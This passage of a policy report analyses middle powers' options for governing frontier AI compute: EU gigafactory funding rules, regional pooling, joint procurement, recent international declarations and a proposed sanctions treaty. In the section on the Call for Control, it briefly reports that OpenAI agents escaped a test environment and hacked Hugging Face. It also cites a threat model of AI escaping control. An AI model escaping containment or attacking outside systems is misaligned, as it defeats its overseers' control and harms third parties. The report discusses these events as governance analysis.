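The subsidy is also smaller than it looks. The EU will pay at most 17 per cent of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, and nothing towards buildings, electricity or staff. To receive the full €1 billion, a large project would need to spend almost €5.9 billion on equipment, which is more than the estimated €4–5 billion minimum for an entire gigafactory.

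In the first phase, a large site would receive €400 million from the EU and national governments over five years, or €80 million a year. At an assumed price of €2 for an H100-hour, that would buy the public 40 million hours a year, about 11 per cent of what 40,000 chips can provide. That is enough for five or six training runs of 10^25 FLOP, but not for one of 10^26, which takes about 70 million hours. The real price may be higher because the contracts include software and support. The consortium must also give public users a large undivided block of chips for exceptionally heavy jobs, but only on a "best-efforts basis".

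### Who gets a site?

Many EU countries would like to host a gigafactory. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations* records 76 expressions of interest in 2025, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. The EU had expected four or five. Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* reported at the time that the authorities would have to merge or drop most of the proposals, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had hinted that countries with AI factories would get priority.

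The tender ranks rival bids on quality, scale and price. According to EuroHPC JU, member states have no role in the evaluation, but they still influence the result because a bid needs matching national money and each government's pledge is tied to a site in a particular country. A poor country with cheap power can therefore lose to a richer neighbour before anyone scores its bid. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists the eighteen member states that signed the joint purchasing agreement. The Netherlands, which has the EU's most important chokepoint, is not among them.

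Governments can also bid together. A cross-border project may pool chips and national contributions, provided one site reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents after expansion. Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain, but both countries also have projects of their own. In November the Portuguese government gave its national candidacy a special status that guarantees a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, as ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports. Spain's consortium includes the Catalan government, Telefónica and Santander.

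The timetable has slipped repeatedly. The Commission once hoped to choose the winners around the end of 2025, but the call opened only in July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives 30 December 2026 as the new deadline for large sites. Winners have up to 18 months after signing to open their sites.

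Some of the delay may reflect doubts about the business. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) said that no bids had arrived. This is weak evidence on its own, because the deadline was still three weeks away and many bidders would have been preparing their papers. But Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing another news outlet, reports that three participants in the application process described growing scepticism about the business model. Industry experts told that outlet that very few companies want to rent compute to train their own models. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* also describes Deutsche Telekom as wary of the economics. At the beginning of December 2026, the EU had a detailed tender and several consortia, but no gigafactory.

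### What control comes with the money?

The gigafactory contracts would settle questions about location and control that most host governments cannot answer for private data centres. Every site must be in an EU member state, and its lead company, the coordinator, must be under EU control. Employees of the coordinator or the hosting company must run critical systems from inside the EU, so someone within reach of a European court could shut down a customer's work. A Public Governance Body, representing the Commission and the governments that provide funding, must approve major changes of ownership.

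The site's users must also be screened. If an access agreement with a foreign customer might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests, the governance body has to approve it first. This requirement applies to the whole site, including chips that a hyperscaler rents and resells.

Other rules are looser for large customers. A hyperscaler can keep control of its own services on the site, and those services may be exempt from the conditions on where data stays. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable are likely to be the American ones the programme is meant to make Europe less dependent on. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, had asked EuroHPC JU to exclude any consortium that non-European cloud companies dominate. The final rules protect the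 coordinator's independence but still let foreign companies join. According to Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026), these include firms from the United States, Britain, Japan and India.

The screening mainly concerns who a user is, so a respectable European company could pass it and then train a model of any size. Because the public authorities will be customers under a long contract, they could also ask to be notified whenever a user exceeds 10^25 FLOP. These notices would give the Commission figures to compare with developers' own reports under the AI Act. Adding the requirement before the contracts are signed in 2027 would be much easier than renegotiating them afterwards.

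### The Nordic countries

The Nordic countries have the clearest example of a small group sharing a supercomputer. LUMI, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, opened in 2022 with roughly 12,000 AMD processors. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking paid about half the cost, and a group of mostly northern European countries paid the rest. These countries divide their half of the computing time according to what each contributed. Norway, Denmark and Iceland can use a large machine without hosting it, and Finland gets the site, the jobs and the expertise.

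A consortium led by Telia and Nokia wants to extend this approach. TelecomTV reports that the consortium's proposed gigafactory would connect sites in Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia and draw on several sources of low-carbon power. The project is still a bid. Norway could not host a site because gigafactories must be in the EU, although Norwegian companies can join consortia.

On expertise, the Nordic Council of Ministers has given about 30 million Danish kroner (about €4 million) to New Nordics AI, a Nordic-Baltic centre that mainly promotes the use of AI. None of this gives the Nordic countries a common rule for reporting training runs, although Norway's data centre register would be a good model for one.

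### ASEAN, the African Union and the Gulf

ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has agreed mostly on guidance. Its 2024 *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* is voluntary and is meant for organisations that design or use AI. In October 2025 its leaders endorsed a regional AI safety network, and negotiators substantially concluded a digital economy agreement that deals mainly with trade. Neither created a shared supercomputer or a common duty on data centres. Individual members and private companies have built the region's AI compute, sometimes in direct competition. When Singapore paused approvals of new data centres between 2019 and 2022, much of the investment went to neighbouring Johor.

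The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, endorsed in July 2024, recommends investment in infrastructure, skills and governance, but it provides no budget for a shared machine and does not bind members. A summit in Kigali in April 2025 proposed an Africa AI Fund of $60 billion, combining public, private and philanthropic money, but this was an ambition without matching national commitments. Hawkins and colleagues' census found AI chips in the large public clouds of only one African country, South Africa, so African countries would gain little by pooling their existing chips. They might gain more by pooling demand, because several governments could together promise a data centre enough business to justify building it.

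The Gulf states have the money to share compute but have mostly competed for it. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each negotiated their own chip imports with Washington, on different terms. Europe 2031 lists a five-gigawatt project in the UAE and three in Saudi Arabia that total 3.5 gigawatts. If all four were built, the two countries would have more than four times the AI capacity that Europe is likely to have at the end of 2026. The Gulf states do not appear to have a joint facility. The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council have linked their electricity grids since 2009, so they can share infrastructure when each gains from it. A shared reserve of computing time for emergencies might work in the same way, but American licences that name particular buyers would make it harder to move work between countries.

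### Common rules and shared inspectors

Aligning rules costs far less than building a gigafactory. It also makes it harder for a secretive developer to avoid a reporting duty by moving to a neighbouring country. If Malaysia and Thailand both require data centres to report large training runs, neither loses business to the other. Both may still lose business to India or the Gulf, particularly training, which can take place far from users. A regional rule therefore works best when reporting takes little effort and the region has something developers can't easily find elsewhere, such as spare power.

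A common register also catches training runs split across countries, which national registers miss. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million H100-hours. A developer that divided it equally among Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia would use about 2.3 million hours in each, well below a national reporting threshold of seven million. Only an office that could add up the three figures would notice. The countries would need to agree on how to count chip-hours and how to identify the same customer in each country, but they could leave inspection and penalties to national law.

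The ASEAN members Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand have an immediate reason to act as a group, because all four were on the list of countries to which the United States extended its chip licensing in November 2026. A joint system for tracking chips would let Singapore match its export declarations with Malaysia's data centre records, and the four could negotiate together with Washington to come off the list. But each may hope to get off the list first with a separate deal, as the UAE did.

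Countries can share inspectors, as Brazil and Argentina do. In 1991 the two created a joint agency, ABACC, to check that neither was diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. Both countries have a strong interest in inspecting properly, and neither has to train a complete inspectorate by itself. Malaysian and Singaporean officials could similarly count chips in each other's data centres. The comparison is weaker for checking what the chips are doing, because that requires access to the records of private companies, which are often based in a third country.

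Sharing is even more useful for evaluating models, because a test result applies to the same model everywhere. The EU already does this by having the Commission supervise general-purpose models for all 27 members, so Malta, for example, doesn't need its own team of biological weapons specialists. African Union members could fund one evaluation team and let each government decide what to do with the findings. The team would cost very little compared with a data centre, but it would depend on developers for early access to unreleased models.

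### A club for building AI

*Capability club*, an essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), proposes a cross-regional group that would include the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Its members would research new ways of building AI, pool compute and data, and help countries in the global south find alternatives to American and Chinese systems. Partners could use the EU's gigafactories if they paid a reasonable contribution and opened their own machines to Europeans. For example, Europeans might get time on Britain's AI Research Resource.

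The exchange is sensible, but the EU can't yet offer its half. There are no gigafactories to share, and the public authorities will own only the computing time they buy. ECFR also advises the club to leave governance until later, because Japan, India and most of the others care more about innovation than regulation. ECFR is probably right about their preferences, but a group that lends out compute needs rules on who can use it, and these could include a requirement to report large runs. Japan could accept such conditions for using a machine in Finland without adopting the EU AI Act.

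Canada already has several agreements that go partway towards such a club. It agreed with Britain in January 2024 to explore sharing compute for researchers. In November 2025 it announced a technology partnership with Australia and India that covers AI. It signed a memorandum on AI with the EU in December 2025 and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany in February 2026. These are statements of intent, and none appears to guarantee a partner a fixed amount of computing time. The gigafactory tender is a firmer opportunity for Canadian companies, because it is open to companies from any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

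### Buying together

Brookings proposes that middle-power governments commit a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as telecommunications, defence and robotics to suppliers from within the group. Japanese, South Korean and European companies could then compete for public contracts in one another's markets. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and building works a year, so redirecting 1 per cent would come to €20 billion a year, twice the public money planned for the gigafactories over several years.

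The purchase commitment has to be binding because suppliers can borrow against a signed contract but not a communiqué. It also has to be reciprocal, or each government would favour its own companies and the market would stay small. Members would get access to shared infrastructure in proportion to what they put in, and a supermajority would decide large allocations so that no single country could block them.

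The obvious difficulty is trade law. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement limits discrimination against foreign suppliers, with exceptions for security. The gigafactory tender shows that the EU is willing to act on security grounds. The tender states that the WTO agreement does not apply, and it restricts participation to protect digital infrastructure. But it admits companies from all OECD countries and Pax Silica signatories, so it hardly favours middle powers over the United States.

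Most of the €2 trillion also goes on things like roads and medicines, and a hospital that must buy from an approved list may get a worse product. Brookings reduces this problem by concentrating on industrial AI and critical systems, where the buyer already cares about who controls the supplier. Procurement contracts are useful for compute governance because a group of governments could refuse to buy any model whose developer would not disclose its training compute and safety tests. A developer might ignore such a request from Chile, but it would be more reluctant to lose public-sector sales in Europe, Japan and South Korea together.

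### Does only a frontier project count?

Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that smaller projects do not make a country sovereign in AI. If the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and if Washington can cut off access without considering its allies, a country needs a frontier system of its own. He calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". He has put the cost of a joint project at about $500 billion over four years. The EU's entire gigafactory programme comes to about $35 billion, or 7 per cent of that, including the private money the EU hopes to attract.

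Leicht expects the United States to resist the coalition by offering individual members better deals, such as data centre investment and an exemption from export controls. He therefore thinks a reliable coalition would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea depend too much on American protection to join at first. Members would have to hand over most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance, so that they would lose a great deal by leaving. He acknowledges that some readers will take the plan as proof that the idea is hopeless.

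Leicht's argument depends on open models falling too far behind the frontier for most purposes and on the United States not becoming a more dependable supplier. Either premise could be wrong. The word "sovereign" also covers needs that differ in cost. A country can keep its tax office working during a dispute by running an older open model on a few thousand chips at home, but it can't match American cyber weapons that way. Leicht's standard fits the second goal, and applying it to the first would make useful precautions look pointless.

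Brookings proposes a different group that would begin with Japan and South Korea, two of the countries Leicht considers unlikely to join. The group would build on Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robots and factories. This focus is easier for both countries to accept because it doesn't challenge American companies in their strongest areas. The group would still need several hundred billion dollars over several years, which Brookings admits is far more than existing European and national funds can provide.

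### What Airbus and CERN show

People who propose joint AI projects usually compare them with Airbus, the European aircraft maker, or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Brookings prefers Airbus as a model because it had a company responsible for delivering a product, its own finances and customers who placed binding orders. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that had a standards association and many members but little capital, and never produced a rival to the large American cloud providers.

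Airbus also divided the benefits among its partners. Factories in different countries made the wings, fuselage and tail, so every partner could point to jobs at home. AI compute is harder to divide because a large training run is much more efficient on one cluster, though separate national sites work well for answering users' questions. Airbus, founded in 1970, did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, and an AI project on that schedule would miss many generations of models.

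CERN shows that countries can jointly pay for one very expensive site for decades, even when most of them will never host it. Twelve states founded it in 1954, and members contribute according to national income. In the late 1960s, members disagreed over where to build a new accelerator. Several wanted to host it, and Britain withdrew from the plan. The project went ahead after its leader proposed building next to the existing laboratory, so members didn't have to choose a new host. The EU might have had an easier time with one gigafactory beside JUPITER than with seven spread across at least seven countries, though fewer governments would then have wanted to pay.

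CERN is a poorer guide to what happens after the machine is built. Its scientists publish their results, and no member loses money when another reads them. A frontier model is commercially valuable and possibly dangerous, so members would argue about who could use it, sell it or see how it worked. Leicht's project would also cost far more, at about $125 billion, whereas CERN spends roughly 1.4 billion Swiss francs a year.

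Both models are limited guides to the problem of dependence on American chips. The first Airbus aircraft flew with engines from the American company General Electric, so a joint project can succeed with an essential foreign part. But an airline could keep flying with engines it already owned, whereas an AI project needs new chips every year or two to keep up. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the Commission signed letters of intent for the gigafactories with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies. The tender calls for sites that foreign law cannot reach, but a European contract cannot stop the US government from refusing an export licence for the next shipment of chips.

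A group can reduce this dependence by buying chips jointly and keeping a reserve, as Brookings suggests. A reserve loses value quickly as newer chips become more cost-effective. It would still keep important services, such as those in hospitals and ministries, running through a dispute of several months, giving the group time to negotiate.

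## Can middle powers bring the United States and China into an agreement?

A coalition of middle powers would leave out the United States and China, where nearly all frontier training takes place. To limit that training, its members would need the two countries' consent or some way to force them. In autumn 2026, two dozen governments tried to persuade them with public statements that neither country signed. In 2025, a group of AI safety researchers had proposed a much harsher method, a treaty under which middle powers would punish any country that tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything.

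### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

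Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing the European Commission and twenty countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Press counts differ, partly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports 22 states, which is probably the number of signatures. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, but her signature does not commit the EU's member states, and France, Italy and Poland did not sign.

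Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some of the absent governments may have wanted to lead their own initiative rather than join someone else's. In line with this, France then hosted a meeting in November that produced a separate declaration, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency in 2027.

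The leaders were reacting partly to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the signatories do not ask anyone to slow AI development. Their first demand would not have prevented the July breach, because it happened during testing, but the second would have required someone to tell other governments about it.

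Some critics think the approach is too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants European and American authorities to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to hold developers liable. The EU could do both, but most of the Call's other signatories have no binding rules on frontier developers to enforce.

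### The Paris Declaration and the UN deadline

Nine countries and nine companies signed a longer text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), in Paris on 9 November. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain, five of which had also signed the Call. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Middle powers thus obtained promises from some of the most important American companies, although the American government did not sign.

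The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers will disclose known risks and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to decline. They also promise to build ways to shut down models, including during training and internal use. Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers. There are no deadlines or penalties. The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards, but each country's authorities decide which standards to set or recognise.

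Two weeks later, at a conference in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that he suggested starting with common safety standards, a system of risk assessment and minimum requirements for independent supervision. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all of the work.

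The UN already has two bodies to build on. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue among governments (dpa-AFX, *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*, 2026). The panel, which published a preliminary report in July 2026, can tell governments what scientists know about a risk, but neither body can inspect a developer.

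### What the missing word "compute" means

Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration mentions compute, chips or data centres. The signatories want to know what models can do and when something goes wrong, but they have not agreed to anything that would let them find out who has enough hardware to train the next model.

This gap matters even for their own purposes. An institution that convenes states when a model crosses a capability threshold must first learn that the model exists, and then get someone to test it. If a developer keeps the model for its own use, a rule on testing before release may never apply. The Paris promises on internal use help, but outsiders would still depend on the developer to keep them. A report that someone had used 10^26 FLOP in a training run would help the institution identify a model to investigate, though it would not show that the model was dangerous.

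Although the Call does not mention compute, its term "verification" could include checks on chips and training runs, and hosts such as Norway, Singapore and the Emirates could offer to report large runs on their own territory. The signatories may have left compute out because the incidents that worried them involved model behaviour. They may also have wanted to avoid a dispute over American export controls or the Emirates' plans for very large data centres. They will probably find it easier to add compute now than after an institution has a fixed mandate.

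The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three days after the Paris meeting, covers cooperation on compute and international governance, as well as defence and AI security. Britain tests models and Norway registers data centres, so the two could draft a common form for reporting training runs and present it to the G20.

### The evaluation network

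The Paris signatories see a role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes that study how to test AI. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission.

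The institutes have jointly tested the same models and compared results. Their first exercise found that small differences in method could change a model's score. This matters because a government could not sensibly convene an emergency meeting over a threshold that a model crossed in Tokyo's tests but not in London's. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

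The network's main advantage in bringing in Washington is that the United States helped found it. American officials can agree on a measurement method there without endorsing an international regulator. But China was not a founding member, and the network cannot make a developer hand over a model. Its members test models, so they would need new expertise, and probably new colleagues, to verify anything about hardware.

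### How Washington and Beijing responded

Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting dialogue drift towards global governance. Both men rejected the kind of institution that the Call's signatories want to explore, although nobody had yet said what it would do.

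Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington the same week. They agreed on a hotline for alerting each other to high-risk AI incidents, but Trump said they had not spent much time on the subject. He said he would rather not cooperate more closely "because we're leading by a lot". The hotline resembles the incident reporting in the Call, but only the two countries will receive the reports.

China did not sign the Call either, but its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN had an important role and that countries should soon form a "consensus-based global governance framework". He also attacked Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, as an exclusive circle that forces countries to pick sides. Consensus would give China a veto, and Beijing risks little by supporting a UN process while Washington blocks it. Still, middle powers can press China to act on its public call for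 a framework more easily than they can press the United States, which has ruled one out.

A column in The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, explains why China might refuse an actual limit. China's models are catching up and it is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so a ceiling now would hold it back just as its advantages grow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace, but also for tighter export controls to preserve democracies' lead. Chinese officials dismissed his proposal as fearmongering. Middle powers could propose a limit without tighter export controls, which is perhaps their best argument for acting as mediators.

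They also have some allies in the American industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported a slowdown, while Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it. At the Security Council, Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member could accept, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also proposed verifying states' commitments and creating a system for reporting incidents. These proposals are close to what the Call's signatories want, but Trump has so far preferred a voluntary code of conduct for companies.

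Stubb thinks guardrails are in both powers' interest. In an interview reported by DCNews, he said he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but would consider placing it elsewhere so that nobody rejected it just because of its UN ties. Støre hopes smaller groups, the G7 and G20, will take up the subject. The G20 seems the better choice because it includes both the United States and China.

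### What earlier treaties suggest

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the one for climate change. A framework convention begins with general aims and regular meetings, and members negotiate binding limits later. The United States and China joined the 1992 climate convention early because it required so little of them. But the binding emission cuts that other countries agreed to at Kyoto in 1997 bound neither, since the US never ratified them and China had no target to meet.

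Middle powers can also write a strict treaty first, even if the great powers stay outside it. Canada and Norway helped lead the campaign that produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, only fourteen months after Canada invited other governments to negotiate it. Although the United States and China never joined, the treaty helped make landmines disreputable and reduce the trade in them. But Finland, Estonia and Latvia, all of which signed the Call, have since left the treaty because they fear Russia.

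This method is harder to apply to frontier AI. A country that gives up landmines makes its own farmers safer whatever the United States does, but a ban on training frontier models would have very little effect among countries that train none. A treaty of middle powers would have to change how outsiders behave, and disapproval alone is unlikely to do that while the outsiders think they are in a race for military power.

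### A treaty designed to apply pressure

The 2025 proposal assumes that AI will eventually automate AI research, after which the leader's advantage can only grow. It predicts that the winner of this race will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to impose its will on everyone else, unless the AI escapes control and kills people everywhere. Middle powers usually respond by allying with a superpower and hoping that it will respect their sovereignty later. The proposal calls this the "Vassal's Wager" and argues that it is a bad bet, because a vassal cannot make its patron's AI safe.

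Members of the agreement would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. A German company could lose access to American models if the United States didn't join. Countries that refused verification and did more dangerous research would face stricter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence.

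The treaty would state in advance which acts trigger which penalty, and all members would impose it together. This would make the response predictable and prevent a superpower from retaliating against only the first country to move. A separate scheme, such as the one in MIRI's draft, would provide the checks.

The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. Until then a government could sign without losing trade or provoking anyone. As more countries joined, a country would lose more by staying outside, and each superpower could damage the other by joining first. The proposers hope this would make the superpowers hurry to cooperate instead of racing each other.

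MIRI has also argued that an agreement against superintelligence could work without every country, provided its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. A treaty could satisfy both 20 per cent tests without meeting this hardware condition.

### How far the Call's signatories are from 20 per cent

The Call's signatories have not agreed to a treaty like this one, so their combined GDP and population are a better measure of the size of the task than of present support. By IMF estimates, world GDP was about $117 trillion in 2025, of which the twenty countries produced about $18 trillion. They have roughly 500 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. To meet the treaty's thresholds, they would need another $5.3 trillion of GDP and about 1.15 billion more people.

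| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| The Call's twenty countries | 15% | 6% |
| Countries that signed the Call, the Paris Declaration or both | 25% | 9% |
| The Call's countries, the rest of the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea | 34% | 12% |
| The Call's countries and India | 19% | 24% |
| The Call's countries, India and Britain | 22% | 25% |
| The Call's countries, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Japan | 23% | 22% |

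These shares use market exchange rates. If the treaty adjusted GDP for price differences, the twenty countries would have only about 12 or 13 per cent, but adding India alone would then put them past both thresholds.

France and Japan, which both signed in Paris, would together be enough to meet the GDP test. The population test is much harder, because even a coalition of nearly all the rich democracies outside the United States would have only about 12 per cent of the world's people. To meet it, the treaty would need either India or several of the most populous developing countries.

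India has little obvious reason to join. It belongs to Pax Silica, signed neither statement, and has a large software industry that would lose from restrictions on American AI services. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria might ask for money and technology in return for joining. A fund like the one Guterres has proposed to help developing countries build AI infrastructure could therefore be more useful to the coalition than another summit in Europe.

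The thresholds also do not account for the supply chain. The Call's signatories include the Netherlands and Germany, home to ASML and Zeiss, but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. A coalition that added India and Britain would meet both thresholds and still be unable to stop shipments of advanced processors or memory chips from Asia.

### Picking off members

Critics of the proposal point out that Washington could threaten or reward members individually, even if the treaty shared the costs carefully among them. Canada, for example, sends about 70 per cent of its goods exports to the United States, while American goods exports to Canada are worth only about 1 per cent of American GDP. Eleven of the twenty signatories also belong to NATO and rely on American protection.

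Many middle powers have recently moved closer to the United States on AI. The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* lists Australia, Finland, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the members in May 2026, and the Netherlands and Germany joined later. None of these governments seems to regard membership as incompatible with the Call, and the two are compatible as long as the Call remains a request.

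One of the researchers behind the proposal accepted the objection as a good one and offered two replies. The treaty could impose very heavy penalties on members that leave. More importantly, leaders who truly believed that superintelligence would end their state, even in the best case, would be difficult to bribe. A simple condition helps to test these replies. A member has reason to stay if

*p* × *V* + *F* > *R* + *O*

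Here *p* is how much a country's own membership reduces the chance of catastrophe, and *V* is the value the country places on avoiding one. *F* is the penalty for leaving, *R* is the retaliation it suffers for staying, and *O* is what Washington offers it to leave.

Conviction about the danger raises *V*, but *p* is close to zero for a small country. Moldova's leaders could be certain of the danger and still leave, because the coalition would be almost as strong without them. If enough countries reasoned this way, the coalition would collapse. It therefore has to rely mainly on the penalty for leaving to keep its members, but a penalty large enough to outweigh American pressure would also discourage countries from joining.

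By contrast, a country that the coalition cannot do without has leverage over the other members. If India joined the twenty countries and Britain, its later departure would reduce the coalition's share of world population from 25 to 7 per cent. India could demand large concessions for staying, and American diplomats would know to approach it first. A coalition well above the thresholds would be much safer than one that only just met them.

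### Pressure late in the race

Another objection is that American or Chinese leaders might accept enormous economic losses from sanctions for a chance to win permanently if they thought superintelligence was two to five years away. The proposers agree that timing is critical. They say diplomacy and trade restrictions could be enough if countries acted early, but they included the most extreme measures because even complete isolation might fail later. One of them would be surprised if the coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use any penalty. In the worse scenarios, he hopes economic measures would slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent.

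How much time they would gain depends on which goods the members control. The compute that chipmakers sell has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If annual sales are *s*, and past sales followed the same pattern, the total stock of chips is

*s* × (1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² + …) ≈ 1.67*s*

Next year's sales would be 2.5*s*, or one and a half times the existing stock. If the United States received no new chips for a year, it would end the year with about 40 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had. That would be a serious delay, but American companies could still train very large models on the chips already installed.

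But only an embargo on finished chips or their memory could work that fast, and it would require Taiwan or South Korea to take part. A Dutch ban on sales of chipmaking machines, the strongest measure available to the Call's signatories, would take two to five years to have an effect, and the race might be over by then.

An embargo on both superpowers would also affect them unequally, because China makes some of its own AI processors while American companies depend on Taiwanese factories. It would probably hurt the American programme more, and the US government would treat it as help for China. To be credible as a neutral coalition, the members would need penalties that hurt China about as much, most likely restrictions on Chinese exports to their own markets, and they would then face retaliation from both powers.

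### The claimed right of self-defence

The proposers want members to recognise extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. They argue that AI lacks the balance that has made nuclear deterrence fairly stable. A country that loses a race to superintelligence may never get another chance to defend itself, so waiting for an attack would be pointless.

This goes well beyond existing law. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act slightly earlier, but they usually apply a test that dates from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces destroyed an American ship supplying rebels in Canada. Under that test, the need for force must be immediate and overwhelming, with no time left for other means. A training run takes months and involves no use of force, and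 even the people running it are uncertain of the outcome.

The closest precedent counts against this argument. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor and claimed it was preventing a future nuclear attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. A treaty among middle powers would not solve the problem either, because it cannot create duties for countries that have not joined, and its members cannot exempt themselves from the UN Charter. The Security Council could authorise force, but the United States and China could each veto it.

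The claim may also be dangerous. A superpower that expected an attack on its data centres would have reason to protect them with threats, and few coalition members could survive an exchange of attacks. Scher and colleagues also keep force as a last resort in MIRI's draft, but they assume that the United States and China would lead the agreement, which makes force against a smaller violator at least conceivable. A coalition of middle powers would be threatening the strongest armed forces in the world. The coalition would lose little real power by dropping the self-defence clause, and law-abiding governments would find it much easier to sign.

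### Forethought's advice: help the United States

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends nearly the opposite. It advises democracies with influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, to help the United States compete with China and insist on a reward. It does not advise them to build frontier models, because it thinks they are very unlikely to catch up.

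Middle powers should first seek, as their reward, access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. Forethought suggests hosting secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, adopting AI so widely that companies would lose a lot by cutting them off, and buying large stakes in AI developers. The economic hope is that AI creates value mostly in combination with factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands. Since about three-quarters of the world economy is outside the United States, much of that value could be too. This hope would fail if one developer got so far ahead that it could charge whatever it liked.

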